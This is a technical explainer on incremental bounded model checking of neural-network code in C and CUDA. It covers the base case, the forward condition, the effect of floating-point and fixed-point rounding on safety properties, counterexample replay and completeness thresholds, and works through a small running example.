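# Incremental bounded model checking of neural-network code: the base case, the forward condition and the inductive condition

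## Neural-network code, safety properties and bounded model checking

Incremental bounded model checking is an automatic method for finding errors in a program or proving that it has none of a stated kind. A tool unrolls the program's loops by a few iterations, translates every execution up to that depth into one logical formula, and passes the formula to a solver, which decides whether any of those executions breaks a stated property. If none does, the tool unrolls the loops a little further and repeats the check. The bound k is the number of iterations unrolled in the current round.

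Researchers have applied the method to neural networks since 2019. They check the program that computes the network's output, usually written in C or CUDA (Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors), rather than the equations it implements. Each round has up to three checks: the base case looks for a violation within the bound, the forward condition tests whether every loop has finished, and the inductive condition tries to prove the property for any number of iterations.

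### A trained network as a program

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of neurons. A neuron takes m numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias:

u = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₘxₘ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to u. ReLU (the rectified linear unit) returns u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), maps any u to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights and biases, which are constants during verification.

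In code, the weighted sum is a loop. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (Sena, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives a typical C version, in which a variable starts at zero, each pass adds the product of one weight and one input, and the bias is added after the last pass. A whole layer is a matrix multiplication, which takes three nested loops. The network's dimensions fix the number of iterations, so these loops always end and their bounds are known in advance. At one point the paper describes feed-forward network code as free of loops, which is true when a code generator has written out every multiplication on its own line, but not of the paper's own listing.

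The ReLU activation function needs only a single if-then-else, as Song, Manino and colleagues (2021) point out in *QNNVerifier*, and a solver can handle that efficiently. The sigmoid activation function needs an exponential, which takes far more computation to reason about.

### Where the code departs from the mathematics

Textbooks define neural networks over the real numbers, but most machine-learning libraries default to 32-bit floating point, which can represent only finitely many numbers and so rounds after every operation. Two loops that add the same products in a different order can therefore produce different sums. For example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216 in 32-bit floats, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

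Rounding can also break a property outright. SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), is a substitute for the sigmoid that takes less computation, and over the real numbers its output always increases with its input. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, write it as one line of C and show that the 32-bit version decreases in places. At 15.0f (the f marks a 32-bit constant) it returns 0.9375, but at the slightly larger input 15.00000286102294921875f it returns the slightly smaller value 0.937499940395355224609375.

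The failure comes from rounding in the denominator. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit floats are 2⁻²⁰ apart, and the larger input is 15 + 3·2⁻²⁰. Adding 1 gives exactly 16 + 3·2⁻²⁰, but above 16 the gap between neighbours doubles to 2⁻¹⁹, so the sum falls halfway between two floats. The standard's tie-breaking rule rounds it up to 16 + 4·2⁻²⁰, which makes the denominator slightly too large. The true quotient is about 1 × 10⁻⁸ above 0.9375, but the quotient with the rounded denominator is about 4 × 10⁻⁸ below it, and the nearest float is the smaller value that Manino and colleagues report.

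A drop that small is harmless on its own, but such errors could grow as they pass through many layers. Determining whether they do requires reasoning about the implementation of the entire network. Verifiers that treat a network as a function on the real numbers cannot detect this growth.

Fixed-point arithmetic, which designers of low-power chips prefer because it uses less energy, is coarser still. A format ⟨m,n⟩ spends m bits on the sign and integer part and n bits on the fraction, so every number is a multiple of 1/2ⁿ. In ⟨5,3⟩, for instance, 3.25 is 00011 followed by 010, meaning 3 + 2/8. Sena, Alves and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks*, give a two-neuron network that computes

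f(x, y) = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y)

and require f to be at least 2.7. For x = 0.749 and y = 0.498 the real-valued answer is 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, which is fine. In ⟨4,6⟩ the two inputs become 47/64 and 31/64 if the conversion rounds down, and the output falls to about 2.69. The weights and the formula are the same as before; only the number of bits has changed, and the property now fails.

### Writing down what "safe" means

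A safety property for a network usually takes the form "if the input lies in region H, the output lies in region G" (x ∈ H ⇒ f(x) ∈ G). It covers only inputs and outputs because nobody can say what a network's intermediate values should be. The best-known case is robustness, where H contains every input within some distance of a chosen one, and G contains every output that ranks the same class highest. In a 2021 example, Sena and colleagues take a 5-by-5 greyscale picture of the letter A, let each pixel deviate by up to 80 grey levels, and require the network to still score "A" above the other letters.

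Testing cannot cover every input in a region like that. With 256 grey levels, there are 256²⁵ possible 5-by-5 pictures, or about 10⁶⁰. Software verifiers consider them all at once by using a harness, a small main program that chooses arbitrary inputs, restricts them to H, calls the network and checks that the output is in G. The harness needs three instructions that ordinary programs do not combine in this way.

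- `nondet_float()`, or its counterpart for another type, returns an arbitrary value. The value is not random. The check has to cover every value that the type can hold.
- `assume(c)` discards every execution in which the condition c is false. It expresses H.
- `assert(c)` reports a violation if any remaining execution makes c false. It expresses G.

Song and colleagues' example checks a network with two inputs and two output scores. It uses `assume` to restrict x₁ to the range from 0 to 2 and x₂ to the range from −0.5 to 0.5, then asserts y₂ > y₁, which requires the network to assign every input in that rectangle to class 2. An array index can also be arbitrary. A 2020 harness by Sena and colleagues checks a function that rescales five pixels to the range from 0 to 1. It picks an arbitrary index into the array and asserts that the pixel at that index is in range, so one assertion covers all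 five pixels.

A harness can easily pass verification without proving anything. Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *CBMC*, a guide to the C model checker of that name, warn that an `assume` affects only the assertions after it, and that if no value satisfies the assumption, every later assertion passes because no execution reaches it. A program without assertions also passes. Their first example is a function that computes absolute values, and CBMC prints "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL" after checking zero conditions. When the user turns on the built-in overflow check, the same function fails at −2,147,483,648, whose negation does not fit in a 32-bit integer.

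### A running example

A network small enough to check on paper makes the later formulas easier to follow. It has a single neuron with weights 2, −3 and 1, no bias, and three inputs, each 0, 1 or 2. All its numbers are integers, so there is no rounding.

```c
int main(void) {
  int w[3] = {2, -3, 1};
  int x[3] = {nondet_int(), nondet_int(), nondet_int()};
  assume(x[0] >= 0 && x[0] <= 2);
  assume(x[1] >= 0 && x[1] <= 2);
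  assume(x[2] >= 0 && x[2] <= 2);

  int i = 0, sum = 0;
  while (i < 3) {
    sum = sum + w[i] * x[i];
    i = i + 1;
  }

  int y = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;    /* ReLU */
  assert(y <= 5);               /* or: assert(y <= 6) */
  return 0;
}
```

There are 27 possible inputs. The sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are 2 and the input with the negative weight is 0, which gives 2·2 − 3·0 + 1·2 = 6. The assertion y ≤ 5 is therefore false, and (2, 0, 2) is the only input that violates it. The assertion y ≤ 6 is true. Both versions are useful because a checker has to find the violation in the first and prove that the second has none.

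### From program to formula

Model checkers describe a program by its states and the steps between them. A state is a snapshot of the value of every variable and the position in the code. The running example needs a snapshot only each time the program reaches the loop condition `i < 3`, so a state s consists of i, sum and the three inputs. Three formulas are then enough to describe the verification problem.

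- I(s) is true of initial states. Here i = 0, sum = 0, and each input is 0, 1 or 2.
- T(s, s′), the transition relation, is true when one step leads from s to s′. While i is below 3, the step adds w[i]·x[i] to sum, adds 1 to i and leaves the inputs alone. Once i is 3 the loop is over, and a further step changes nothing.
- φ(s) is true of safe states. Here a state is safe if i is still below 3, or if ReLU of sum is at most 5 (at most 6 in the true version).

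With the input (2, 0, 2) the pair (i, sum) goes through (0, 0), (1, 4), (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the last of these states violates φ for the bound 5. The following formula describes all executions of that length, for all 27 inputs at once:

I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ T(s₂, s₃) ∧ T(s₃, s₄)

The sign ∧ means "and". In the formulas, k counts states, and four states have three steps between them, so a loop with three iterations needs k = 4.

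Tools arrive at such a formula by unwinding, which means replacing the loop by k copies of its body. An `if` with the loop condition guards each copy, so a copy that the program does not need does nothing. The tool then renames variables so that each receives a value only once (programmers of compilers call this static single assignment form), and assignments turn into equations. For three copies of the loop body, after simplification:

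sum₁ = 2·x₀
sum₂ = sum₁ − 3·x₁
sum₃ = sum₂ + x₂
y = sum₃ if sum₃ > 0, otherwise 0

The tool adds y > 5, the negation of the assertion, to these equations and the limits on the inputs, then checks whether any values satisfy them all. The values x₀ = 2, x₁ = 0, x₂ = 2 do, so the formula is satisfiable, and these values are a counterexample that a programmer can feed back into the network. If y > 6 replaces y > 5, the formula is unsatisfiable, so no execution of this length violates the property.

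An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides the question. An ordinary SAT solver handles only true-or-false variables, so a multiplication of two 32-bit integers must first become a circuit of individual bits. An SMT solver also has rules for integers, fixed-width bit-vectors, floating-point numbers and arrays, and can often simplify an expression before breaking it into bits. With bit-vectors and floats, it reproduces the machine's arithmetic exactly, including rounding and overflow, which is how a checker can find the SoftSign counterexample.

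An unsatisfiable formula does not by itself prove that the property holds. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the guide to another C verifier, distinguishes three verdicts. FALSE means that the solver has found a violation. TRUE means that it has found none and the unwinding has covered the loops completely. UNKNOWN means that it has found none but the loops could run further, in which case the incremental method raises the bound.

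### Origins

Bounded model checking began with hardware. The model checkers of the 1990s stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), which represent Boolean expressions compactly but grew too large for many real circuits. In 1999 Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, proposed looking only for counterexamples of a given length k, encoding the search as a Boolean formula for a SAT solver, and increasing k step by step. Their introductory example is a three-bit register that should be empty after three shifts but, because of a deliberate error, shifts in a 1 each time instead of a 0. The paper already uses the formula I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂), with states numbered from zero.

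A search for errors needs some reason to stop if the design has no errors. In *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver*, Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck (2000) supplied a reason by using induction over several states at a time. Their method checks that the first k states are safe, then that k safe states in a row always lead to another safe one. They called it induction with depth, and it is now usually called k-induction. They tried it on circuit designs at the chip maker Xilinx and found, somewhat to their surprise, that most examples needed little depth.

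Bounded model checking moved to software in 2004, when Clarke, Kroening and Lerda presented CBMC in *A Tool for Checking ANSI-C Programs*. CBMC copies loop bodies as described above and adds an assertion after the last copy that fails if the loop could have continued. It relied on a SAT solver. Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) trace the history of a later tool, ESBMC, in their survey *ESBMC*. Lucas Cordeiro began the tool as a doctoral student at Southampton, and it first appeared in 2009. It took over CBMC's front end but translated programs for SMT solvers from the start, and it gained k-induction some years later.

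Work on neural networks followed a decade later. In *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019) used a version of ESBMC for graphics processors to search for images that a small network misclassifies. CUDA programs leave the matrix arithmetic to Nvidia's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries, so the team wrote operational models, which are simplified source code that replaces a library during verification. Their 2020 paper added fixed-point arithmetic and stated the three checks of a round as formulas over I, T and φ. The 2021 work moved to plain C and covered more activation functions. Manino and colleagues then built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of 912 verification tasks on neural-network code with known answers. It has been part of SV-COMP, the annual competition for software verifiers, since the 2026 edition. Cordeiro co-authored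 all these papers on neural-network code, so much of what is known about the method in this field comes from ESBMC's developers.

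## The base case: searching for a violation up to a bound

Each round starts with the base case, which looks for an execution that breaks the property within the current bound. In their 2020 paper, Sena and colleagues write it as a single formula over the initial states I, the transition relation T and the safe states φ:

B(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬φ(s₁) ∨ … ∨ ¬φ(sₖ))

The sign ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". As before, the I and T terms restrict the k states to a possible execution of the program. The bracket requires at least one of those states to be unsafe. If a solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they describe every step of an execution that reaches an unsafe state, and the search ends. If B(k) is unsatisfiable, no execution has an unsafe state among its first k states, though one may occur later.

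In the running example with the assertion y ≤ 5, B(1), B(2) and B(3) are unsatisfiable because φ holds in every state with i below 3. B(4) is satisfiable, since the sum is complete in the fourth state.

When the bound grows by one each round, earlier rounds have already ruled out a violation in every state except the last, so the bracket could be shorter. But if the user chooses a larger step, a violation may lie in any of the newly added states. ESBMC's default step is 1. Sena and colleagues warn that other steps can slow verification and may not give the shortest counterexample.

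Kroening and colleagues give a C program whose error takes two loop iterations to appear. On each pass, the loop may or may not take a lock. The loop then releases the lock if an unsigned counter is not zero, and subtracts 1 from the counter. If the first pass does not take the lock, the counter is 0 and the subtraction wraps it to the largest unsigned value. The second pass then releases a lock the program does not hold, and an assertion fails. CBMC misses the error at bound 1 and finds it at bound 2.

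### Cutting off unfinished loops

Software model checkers work on an unwound copy of the program, so they need a rule for executions that are still inside a loop when the copies run out. The base case discards them with an unwinding assumption. With two copies of the loop body, the running example becomes:

```c
if (i < 3) {
  sum = sum + w[i] * x[i];
  i = i + 1;
  if (i < 3) {
    sum = sum + w[i] * x[i];
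    i = i + 1;
    assume(!(i < 3));         /* unwinding assumption */
  }
}
int y = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
assert(y <= 5);
```

After the second copy i is 2, the condition in `assume` is false, and the execution ends there without reaching the assertion.

Without that line, the rest of the program would use a partial sum. For example, the assertion "if x[1] is 2, then y is 0" holds in the real program, because the sum is then at most 2·2 − 3·2 + 1·2 = 0. With only one copy of the loop body, the sum is 2·x[0], which can be 4, so the checker would report a violation that no real run produces. An unwinding assertion in the same place, which the forward condition uses, would cause a different false alarm, because it fails whenever the loop needs another pass.

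Discarding executions is normally unsound, as Sena and colleagues acknowledge in their 2019 paper, because a discarded execution may contain an error. It does no harm here because the base case only reports violations, and the assumption cannot create one. If a round finds no violation, it rules out violations only in the executions that fit within the bound.

The first three rounds of the running example go as follows.

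| Copies of the loop body | i after the last copy | Inputs that reach the assertion | Result for y ≤ 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | nothing found |
| 2 | 2 | none | nothing found |
| 3 | 3 | all 27 | violation at (2, 0, 2) |

Neural-network code tends to behave in this all-or-nothing way because the loops in a matrix multiplication have a fixed length, and an assertion about the network's output comes after all of them. The loop in the lock program, by contrast, can stop after any number of passes, so some executions survive at every bound. One network in the 2020 paper takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits as input. If its code adds up the products for each neuron in a plain loop, the base case has no output to check until the bound reaches 784. A higher starting bound or a larger step avoids most of those empty rounds.

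Checks inside the loop can fail much sooner. `assume` affects only what comes after it, so an overflow in the first pass through the loop shows up in the first round, even though the unwinding assumption then discards the execution.

### From unwound code to concrete inputs

To produce equations like those in the previous section, CBMC first translates the source code into a simpler language in which every loop, `if` and `switch` becomes a conditional jump. ESBMC does much the same. A symbolic execution engine then steps through this program with symbols in place of the unknown inputs and writes the equations in single-assignment form. Where two branches meet, as in ReLU, the equation contains a choice between their values. Each `assume` adds a constraint.

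ESBMC simplifies the equations in several ways before passing them to the solver. Sena and colleagues describe the main ones in their 2021 paper. Constant folding evaluates every expression that does not depend on the inputs, which in the running example includes i and every test of i < 3. Slicing removes equations that do not affect the assertion. ESBMC can also query the solver during symbolic execution to check whether a branch can be taken. In the paper's example, x and y are each 0 or 1, so x + 4y is never negative and ESBMC drops the ReLU around it. It keeps the ReLU around 2x − 3y, which ranges from −3 to 2.

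Another simplification, expression balancing, regroups a long sum such as ((a + b) + c) + d into (a + b) + (c + d). Sena and colleagues found it crucial for making verification viable, and they call the regrouped formula semantically equivalent to the original. This is true for fixed-point additions that wrap around on overflow, but not for floating-point additions, where the rounding depends on the order. A verifier that regroups a floating-point sum is therefore no longer checking exactly the program that will run.

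When the solver finds a violation, such as (2, 0, 2) in the running example, the tool maps the values back to the variables and lines of the source code and prints them as a trace that ends at the failed assertion. For the absolute-value function in the previous section, CBMC's formula has 221 variables and 203 clauses, and the SAT solver took about four milliseconds to find the input that overflows.

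### Searching for an adversarial image

An adversarial image is close to an image that the network classifies correctly, but the network assigns it to a different class. To search for one, a harness has to define both "close" and "different class". The vowel networks that Sena and colleagues checked in 2019 and 2020 read 5-by-5 pictures of A, E, I, O and U, and have one output neuron for each vowel. The harness makes all 25 pixels arbitrary and computes the distance between this arbitrary image p and a known image q:

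δ(p, q) = √((p₁ − q₁)² + … + (p₂₅ − q₂₅)²)

An `assume` statement keeps only the images for which δ is at most a limit γ. With pixel values between 0 and 1, γ = 0.5 allows one pixel to change by half its range, or all 25 pixels to change by 0.1 each.

If the distance limit γ is too large, the search can report a correct classification as a violation. The paper's A and O are 2.449 apart, which is √6, the distance between two black-and-white images that differ in six pixels. The 2019 experiments included searches around an O with γ = 2.5 and γ = 3.5. If the starting image was that same O, both searches included the paper's A, and a network that classifies that image as an A is correct.

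The 2020 condition for a misclassification uses a threshold V. If n_D is the output of the neuron for the right vowel, the solver has to find an image for which

n_D < V, and nᵢ ≥ V for at least one other output neuron i.

Many misclassifications do not meet this condition. Suppose V is 0.5, the right answer is A, and every score except those for A and O is close to 0.

| Score for A | Score for O | Highest score | Does the base case report it? |
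|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | O | yes |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | O | no, because A is still above V |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | O | no, because no score reaches V |

A program that picks the highest score would answer O every time. In practice, all the scores do sometimes stay below the threshold. For a clean picture of a U, the 2020 paper lists the inputs to the sigmoid in the output layer. The largest is −0.556, apparently at the neuron for U, and the others are all below −6. The sigmoid turns −0.556 into about 0.36, which is by far the highest score but would still be below the threshold if V were 0.5.

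The 2021 assertion from the previous section instead requires the right class to score higher than every other class. Any image that meets the threshold condition also violates this assertion, since a score of at least V is higher than a score below V. But an image can violate the assertion without meeting the threshold condition, so a search that finds no image meeting the condition proves less than one that finds no violation of the assertion. The 2021 example also limits each pixel separately instead of the overall distance. Separate limits are linear constraints, which Sena and colleagues note tend to make verification faster. ESBMC returned a counterexample image for the letter A in the format ⟨8,8⟩.

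### A violation that comes from rounding

Every number in the fixed-point format ⟨4,6⟩ is a multiple of 1/64, so a solver can store it as a ten-bit integer. Song and colleagues put the source code into this form by converting numbers with `fxp_float_to_fxp` and replacing + and \* with `fxp_add` and `fxp_mult`. The encoding also reproduces overflow. The format ⟨5,2⟩ covers −16 to 15.75, so with wrap-around arithmetic, adding 0.25 to 15.75 gives −16.

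The previous section introduced a network with two hidden neurons that computes f(x, y) = ReLU(2x − 3y) + ReLU(x + 4y) and must return at least 2.7. The input is x = 0.749 and y = 0.498, or 47.936 and 31.872 in 64ths. The conversion has to round both values, and the verdict depends on how it rounds them.

| Inputs | x | y | 2x − 3y | x + 4y | f | f ≥ 2.7? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 0.749 | 0.498 | 0.004 | 2.741 | 2.745 | yes |
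| Truncated | 47/64 | 31/64 | 1/64 | 171/64 | 172/64 = 2.6875 | no |
| Rounded to nearest | 48/64 | 32/64 | 0 | 176/64 | 176/64 = 2.75 | yes |

Sena and colleagues print 2.6867 for the violation, which is probably a slip for 2.6875, since 2.6867 is not a multiple of 1/64. The weights are whole numbers, so the multiplications are exact and all the error comes from converting the inputs. When both ReLUs receive positive values, f equals 3x + y. Truncation lowers x by 0.014625 and y by 0.013625, so f drops by 0.0575, which is more than its margin of 0.045 above 2.7.

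The limit in the assertion needs converting too. In 64ths, 2.7 is 172.8. If the conversion truncates this to 172/64, the limit becomes 2.6875, which is exactly what the network returns, so the assertion passes. Rounding the limit up to 173/64 preserves the violation and cannot cause a false alarm, because the output is a multiple of 1/64. An upper limit should be rounded down instead. The 2021 paper warns in a footnote that users should check how their constants round.

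The 2020 paper also gives the inputs as x, y ∈ [0.749, 0.498], but the lower end is above the upper end, so the interval is empty. Copying it literally into an `assume` would discard every execution, and the assertion would pass without being checked. The 2021 version gives a single point instead.

### What exact arithmetic costs

A solver could treat these numbers as real numbers. Sena and colleagues (2019) cite earlier work on ESBMC which found that solvers handle linear real arithmetic faster than bit-vectors, because the result does not depend on how the machine stores a number. For the same reason, a solver using real arithmetic would compute 2.745 in the example above and miss the violation. They therefore used a logic of arrays and bit-vectors, and attributed their run times of many hours to the bit-level precision.

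Most of the difficulty comes from multiplication. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers means adding up as many as 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products. The first layer of the digit network has 784 inputs and 24 neurons, so it needs 18,816 multiplications, though each has a constant weight on one side, which makes the circuits smaller. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009) criticised CBMC's purely propositional encoding because its formulas grow sharply when a program handles wide numbers and lose the high-level structure that a solver could use to simplify them.

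Floating-point numbers take still more work. A 32-bit float has a sign bit, eight bits for the exponent and 23 for the significand (the digits). To add two of them, a circuit has to shift one significand until the exponents match, add, shift the result back into standard form and round it. CBMC lets the user declare floats of any width and set the rounding mode. ESBMC lets the user choose between a fixed-point and a floating-point encoding, and *Finding Software Vulnerabilities in Open-Source C Projects via Bounded Model Checking* (2023) lists this choice among the tool's three key settings.

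Verifying a ReLU network over the real numbers is NP-complete for the usual properties. For quantized networks, which compute with a small number of bits, Song and colleagues cite a proof that the problem is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the input size. Most theorists believe PSPACE-hard problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Using fewer bits does not reliably make verification faster. Song and colleagues found that verification time rose with the number of bits only below 16 bits, and only for certain properties.

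### Replaying a counterexample

A reported violation is easy to check. The programmer replaces the `nondet` calls with the input values from the trace, compiles the program with an ordinary compiler and runs it. If the assertion fails, the error is real, even if the verifier made mistakes.

This step is worthwhile because verifiers sometimes report violations that do not exist. When Manino and colleagues ran eight verifiers on programs with known answers, 121 of the 426 violations CBMC reported were false, as were 82 of 153 from Pinaka and 12 of 39 from UAutomizer, two other C verifiers. All 86 violations ESBMC reported were real.

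Functions from the C mathematics library, such as the exponential, caused many of the false reports. A verifier that has no source code for `expf` may treat its result as an arbitrary value, and the solver can then pick a value that breaks the property. The team added C implementations of these functions from MUSL, an open-source version of the C standard library. On the 180 programs that call such functions, adding them removed almost all the false reports from CBMC and Pinaka, with hardly any loss of correct verdicts.

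The verifier may also have used different arithmetic from the real program. In the 2020 searches for adversarial images, ESBMC ran in a fixed-point mode with 32 bits on each side of the point, whereas the cuBLAS routine that the networks call, `cublasSgemm`, multiplies matrices of 32-bit floats. The checked code also read the sigmoid from a lookup table, which Sena and colleagues say could produce a false adversarial case. They replayed every image they had found with scripts in MATLAB, a numerical computing environment, and all of them were real adversarial cases. This is good evidence about the trained network but weaker evidence about the CUDA program, because MATLAB by default computes with 64-bit floats and does not call the same library.

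A violation is therefore best replayed on the system where the network will run. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that the result depends on the precision of the numbers as well as the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 in 32-bit floats but 1 in 64-bit floats. Parallel hardware may change the order of additions from one run to the next, so a narrow violation may still occur even if one replay does not reproduce it.

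The input values also have to be exact. The two SoftSign inputs from the previous section both become 15.00000 when printed to five decimal places, and the violation disappears. CBMC's traces avoid this problem by giving each value in binary as well as in decimal.

Manino and colleagues did a large replay of this kind when they built their benchmark. They took 208 properties for which verifiers that work with real numbers had found counterexamples, translated the networks into C, and ran the counterexamples on the C code. The violation was still there for 206 of the properties. None of the eleven known counterexamples for the other two still worked, and the team dropped both from the collection.

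## The forward condition: checking that every loop has finished

With the assertion y ≤ 6, the base case of the running example finds no violation at one, two or three copies of the loop body, and it would find none at a thousand. A tool that ran only the base case would have no way to determine when to stop. The forward condition tests whether any execution can continue past the current bound. If none can, the base case has already covered every execution of the program.

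Sena and colleagues write it in their 2020 paper as:

F(k) = I(s₁) ∧ T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬ψ(sₖ)

The forward condition F(k) differs from the base case only in its last term. The predicate ψ(s) is true when every loop has completed its iterations in state s, which means i = 3 in the running example. If F(k) is satisfiable, some execution is still inside a loop at its k-th state, so the bound is too small. If F(k) is unsatisfiable, every execution has finished by its k-th state.

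In the running example, i is 0, 1, 2 and 3 in the states s₁ to s₄. F(1), F(2) and F(3) are therefore satisfiable, but F(4) is not. Every state after s₄ is a copy of s₄. The check of B(4) covered s₁ to s₄ for all 27 inputs and found no unsafe state, so no execution of any length violates y ≤ 6.

### Why the formula leaves out the safety property

F(k) omits φ because the base case has just checked φ in the same k states, so an unsatisfiable F(k) does not by itself prove that φ holds. For example, F(4) is also unsatisfiable with the false assertion y ≤ 5, because the loop ends after three iterations whatever the program asserts afterwards. ESBMC's documentation page *Verification Algorithms* therefore lists running the base case first as a soundness requirement.

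The base case must also have reached the same bound as the forward condition. In *Model Checking C Programs with Loops via k-Induction and Invariants* (Rocha, Ismail and colleagues, 2015), the pseudocode adds 1 to k between the base case and the forward condition. On the running example with y ≤ 5, the base case would find no violation with two copies of the loop body, and the forward condition would then check three copies, where the loop finishes. If the forward condition tested only whether the loop had finished, the tool would declare a faulty program safe. In this older version, the forward condition also checks the safety property, which prevents the mistake.

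Sena and colleagues write in the 2020 paper that φ(s) ∧ ψ(s) is unsatisfiable by construction, because termination and error exclude each other. This conflicts with their definitions, since φ describes safe states and a program that has finished safely satisfies both formulas. They probably meant ¬φ(s) ∧ ψ(s), which would be unsatisfiable if a failed assertion aborts the program before it counts as finished. The slip does not affect F(k), which does not use φ.

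### Unwinding assertions

On the unwound program, the forward condition replaces each unwinding assumption with an unwinding assertion and drops the program's own assertions. In the unwound running example, the line after the last copy of the loop body becomes:

```c
assert(!(i < 3));         /* unwinding assertion */
```

With two copies, i is 2 at that point, so the assertion fails and the tool raises the bound. An assumption in its place would discard the executions that the check is meant to detect, so the check would pass at every bound. A program with several loops gets one unwinding assertion per loop, and all of them must hold.

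| Copies of the loop body | i after the last copy | Base case for y ≤ 6 | Forward condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | nothing found | satisfiable | none yet |
| 2 | 2 | nothing found | satisfiable | none yet |
| 3 | 3 | nothing found | unsatisfiable | safe |

Checking the forward condition takes little computation for network code. Constant folding evaluates every test of the loop counter i before the solver starts, and slicing removes the weights and products because no unwinding assertion uses them. The solver does nearly all its work on a network in the base case.

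Not all tools count iterations the same way. According to the CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding*, which covers CBMC, a loop with the condition `i < 100` needs a limit of 101, because the program evaluates the condition once more before it leaves the loop. By that count the running example needs a limit of 4, which happens to match the number of states in F(4). However, the manual's listing for a limit of five has five copies of the body followed by the unwinding assertion, and a loop with exactly five iterations would pass that assertion. A user who is unsure can safely set the limit one higher, since the guard around the extra copy is false and the copy does nothing.

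### Completeness thresholds

A completeness threshold is a search bound large enough that finding no violation within it proves the property holds. *Computational challenges in bounded model checking* (Clarke, Kroening and colleagues, 2005) defines it, for a finite model M and a property φ, as any number CT such that if no execution of CT or fewer steps violates φ, then M satisfies φ.

The smallest threshold is 0 if the property is true, because the conclusion holds without any search. If the property is false, it is the length of the shortest counterexample. In the running example, it is 0 for y ≤ 6 and 3 for y ≤ 5. Finding the smallest threshold is therefore at least as hard as checking the property, so in practice people look for a number that is certainly large enough.

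The bound at which every loop is completely unrolled is a completeness threshold. It doesn't depend on the property, so it is 3 for both versions of the running example, and it can be far larger than necessary. Rocha and colleagues give a program that starts with an arbitrary unsigned x, runs `while (x > 0) x--;` and asserts x = 0. The assertion is true, so the smallest threshold is 0, but with 32-bit integers the loop can run 2³² − 1 times, and a tool must unroll all of those iterations to show that the loop has finished. F(k) tests whether the loops have finished, which is sufficient but not necessary for k to be a completeness threshold, although Sena and colleagues describe ψ as the formula for states "satisfying the completeness threshold".

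Early work on hardware estimated thresholds from the graph of a system's states, in which every possible step is an arrow. The diameter of this graph is the largest distance from one state to another that it can reach, where distance is the length of the shortest path. Biere and colleagues observed in 1999 that the diameter is a completeness threshold for safety properties, because if a system can reach an unsafe state, it can do so along a shortest path, which is never longer than the diameter. Several researchers later noticed that only paths from an initial state matter, which gives the smaller initialized diameter. Kroening, Ouaknine and colleagues point out in *Linear Completeness Thresholds for Bounded Model Checking* that the diameter is tight in the worst case, meaning that no smaller number that depends on the diameters alone works for every system.

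Computing the diameter is hard because the number of states in the graph can be exponential in the number of variables. The recurrence diameter, the length of the longest path that visits no state twice, is easier to test with an ordinary solver. The solver searches for a path of k steps with no repeated state, and if none exists, the recurrence diameter is less than k. However, the recurrence diameter can overestimate the diameter. In a system of five states with a step from each state to every other, the diameter is 1 and the recurrence diameter is 4. *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) cites a theorem that the recurrence diameter is never smaller than the diameter and can be exponentially larger in the number of state variables.

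Clarke and colleagues name counters as the main cause of extremely long loop-free paths in circuits. Loops in network code also have counters. The counter changes on every pass, so no execution of the running example repeats a state before it finishes. Both diameters, measured from the initial states, are therefore 3, the number of iterations. A 32-bit counter could take more than four billion values, but in network code it stops at the size of a layer.

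### Thresholds for memory safety

Diameters don't help with a program that must work on arrays of any size, because such a program has infinitely many states and its diameters are in general infinite. Reinhard, Fasse and Jacobs (2023), in *Completeness Thresholds for Memory Safety*, therefore define a threshold as a set of inputs instead of a number of steps. For an input x with possible values X, a subset Q of X is a completeness threshold if correctness for every x in Q implies correctness for every x in X.

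Their example is a bubble sort inside a larger program, and the question is whether the program ever accesses memory outside an array of size s. They first remove all code that the array's size cannot affect, including the outer loop of the sort. This leaves an inner loop that compares neighbouring elements a[i] and a[i+1], and a later read at a fixed index. For each possible error, they work out which array sizes would expose it. With the constants in one of their scenarios, the program is safe for arrays of every size if it is safe for arrays of size 2, so checking that one size is enough.

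Such a result also frees computing time. Suppose the same program handles a list of length n, and a checker can only just verify it for s and n up to 10. With s fixed at 2, the checker might extend the proof to lists of length 15 in about the same time.

A similar shortcut might work for a network's array accesses, since its inner loop reads w[i] and x[i] in the same way for any number of inputs. It would not work for an assertion about the network's output, because the output depends on all the weights, and a proof for a version with two inputs does not cover the version with 784. The theory is also new, and Reinhard (2024), in *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software*, restricts it to programs that iterate over arrays without allocating or freeing memory.

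### How many rounds a feed-forward network needs

A feed-forward network computes each layer once, and its dimensions fix how many times each loop runs, so the forward condition always holds at some bound.

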